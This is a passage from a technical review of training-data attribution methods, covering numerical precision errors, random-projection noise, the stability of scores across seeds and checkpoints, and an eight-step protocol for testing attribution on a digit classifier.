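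Higher precision removes the rounding error, but gradients remain sensitive to small changes. The internal states in the two formats differed by only about 1%. If differences that small can completely change a gradient's direction, a few training steps might do the same, and that drift would reflect a change in the model rather than rounding error.

Numerical errors can also be rare but very large. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports that bf16 and fp32 gradients agreed for most texts, but the early-layer gradients of a few texts were far too large in bf16, in one case by a factor of more than 1,000. These texts distorted averages of squared gradients but barely affected a sum that was linear in the gradients. Curvature estimates and an example's score for its own loss use products of a gradient with itself, so they are more vulnerable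 to these errors than Grad-Dot scores between different examples. Running only the lower layers' backward pass in fp32 cut the error for the affected texts to about 2% of its original size.

Numerical error can differ between checkpoints even when they all use the same number format. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), one attention gradient for the text of a book was about 100 times too long at checkpoint 8,000, although the layer's output was wrong by only 0.2%. The same kind of error was smaller at an earlier checkpoint. Error that grows during training could easily be mistaken for drift in the attribution scores.

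Random projection adds another error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) puts the noise in a cosine at about 0.09 with 128 dimensions. The same rule gives 0.004 with 65,536 dimensions. A projection that preserves inner products does not necessarily preserve influence function scores, because those scores involve an inverted curvature matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) analyses when projection preserves them, with and without damping.

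The precision a method needs depends on the gaps between scores. According to *GRASP* (2026), the predicted order of two subsets of training data is correct if the difference between their errors is smaller than the true gap. The same condition applies to two individual training examples. If each score is off by at most 0.01, examples whose true scores differ by 0.05 will stay in the right order, but examples that differ by only 0.005 may not.

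### Claims no finer than the data support

Attribution scores are sometimes stable enough to support claims about a kind of training data but not about single examples. Bouadi and colleagues tested this on their small model for tabular data. The program that generated its synthetic training tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it added missing values, confounding or misleading shortcuts.

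They measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between all pairs of attribution vectors from different seeds and checkpoints. For the grouped version, they rescaled each vector so that its absolute scores summed to 1, averaged the scores of tasks that shared a mechanism, and compared the mechanism rankings. They also retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% of tasks and measured how much more its average AUC on 22 real datasets fell than after random removals.

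| Method | Stability, single tasks | Stability, grouped by mechanism | Extra fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Grouping raised stability modestly for every method. Averaging alone does not explain the rise, because random groups would shrink the real differences between tasks along with the noise, leaving reliability about the same. The tasks in a group must have something in common, or different variants of the model must rely on interchangeable tasks from the same group, as Bouadi and colleagues suggest. Repeating the calculation with random groups of the same sizes would be a useful check, particularly if there are few mechanisms to rank.

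The stability measure combines agreement across seeds with agreement across checkpoints, so a stability of 0.85 could mean 0.95 across seeds and 0.75 across checkpoints, or the reverse. Only the first case would be evidence of substantial drift.

The last column is a check on accuracy. Representation similarity gave fairly stable rankings, but removing its top tasks did less harm than removing random ones. Influence functions did best, and more clearly so when Bouadi and colleagues removed 5% of the tasks. AUC then fell by 0.013, compared with 0.002 (standard deviation 0.004) for random removals. At 10%, AUC fell more for TracIn and TRAK than for random removals, but the differences are too small to distinguish from noise of that size.

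Nautiyal found a sharper limit on how detailed attributions can be in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for answering one nonsense word with another, but only during an early window of training. Attribution methods placed the rewarded answers at the top of their rankings more than four times as often as chance. Ranking by gradient length alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had found the steps that changed the model, but among answers from those steps, they picked out the rewarded ones no better than chance.

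Scoring answers separately did not establish which ones the model had learned the behaviour from. At one checkpoint, the AUC for picking out answers that contained the behaviour was 0.624, clearly above chance. With new answers sampled from the same checkpoint, the AUC was 0.526, indistinguishable from chance. The model was the same in both cases, so drift does not explain the difference.

Rankings can also be more stable when the question is narrower. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) examines the effect of each example on its own loss, and finds these rankings considerably more stable across training runs than K and Søgaard's scores for test examples. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ, but it fits with the evidence that extreme examples keep their rank better than others. Scores may support the claim that an example is an outlier even when they can't support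 the claim that it caused a particular prediction.

### A protocol

The developer of the digit classifier could test a method as follows.

1. **State the target.** For example, the change in test loss if one training image is missing from the next five epochs, averaged over batch orders. Fix 1,000 training images, 50 test images and the length of the list to act on, say the top 20.
2. **Train four runs with different seeds.** Save checkpoints at epochs 2, 5, 10 and 20.
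3. **Score every checkpoint in the same way.** Use fp32 and the same damping throughout. If the method involves random projection or sampling, repeat it at one checkpoint to measure that noise separately.
4. **Measure drift.** For each test image, calculate the cosine, Spearman correlation and top-20 overlap between different runs at the same epoch, which gives the noise ceiling, and between different runs at different epochs.
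5. **Add controls.** Rank the training images by gradient length alone and by pixel similarity to the test image.
6. **Measure real effects early and late.** Choose 20 training images at random and the ten with the largest average absolute scores. From one run's checkpoints at epochs 2 and 20, train for five more epochs without each image, using 20 batch orders. This takes 1,200 short runs, each of which serves all 50 test images.
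7. **Check the measured effects.** Split the batch orders into two halves and see whether they give similar effects. If they don't, use more orders or remove groups of images. Until the halves agree, a poor match with the scores is no evidence against the method.
8. **Compare both sets of scores with both sets of effects.** Scores that are useful for attribution should match the effects better than the controls do.

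Suppose the results for epochs 2 and 20 are as follows.

| Measure | Noise ceiling | Epoch 2 against epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Top-20 overlap | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The ranking has changed by much more than noise would explain, although the largest scores have been more stable. Suppose also that each epoch's scores correlate at 0.6 with the effects measured from the same epoch and at 0.2 with those measured from the other. The method then works at both checkpoints, but the developer cannot reuse the old scores. With 30 removed images, a single correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.19. Using 50 test images reduces this error by less than 50 independent measurements would, because the test images all share the same removals.

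| Scores | Match with measured effects | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Accurate at both checkpoints | The old scores can stand in for new ones, for the stated target and between the tested checkpoints. |
| Stable | Inaccurate | The method gives a repeatable ranking, but there is no evidence that it ranks the effects of training examples. |
| Drifting | Accurate at both checkpoints | The effects have probably changed if each set of scores fits its own checkpoint best. The scores need recomputing, and the change shows when examples matter. |
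| Drifting | Inaccurate | The drift is no evidence about the training examples. It may come from noise, numerical error or changes in the gradients that have little to do with the effects. |

Stable scores with moderate accuracy do not show that the effects stayed the same. If the scores correlate at 0.6 with the effects at both checkpoints, the correlation between the two sets of effects could still be as low as −0.28. If the scores correlate at 0.9 with the effects at both checkpoints, it must be at least 0.62. If the scores are accurate at only one checkpoint, as can happen with influence functions before and after convergence, the developer can use them at that checkpoint but cannot tell from a change in the scores whether the effects changed.
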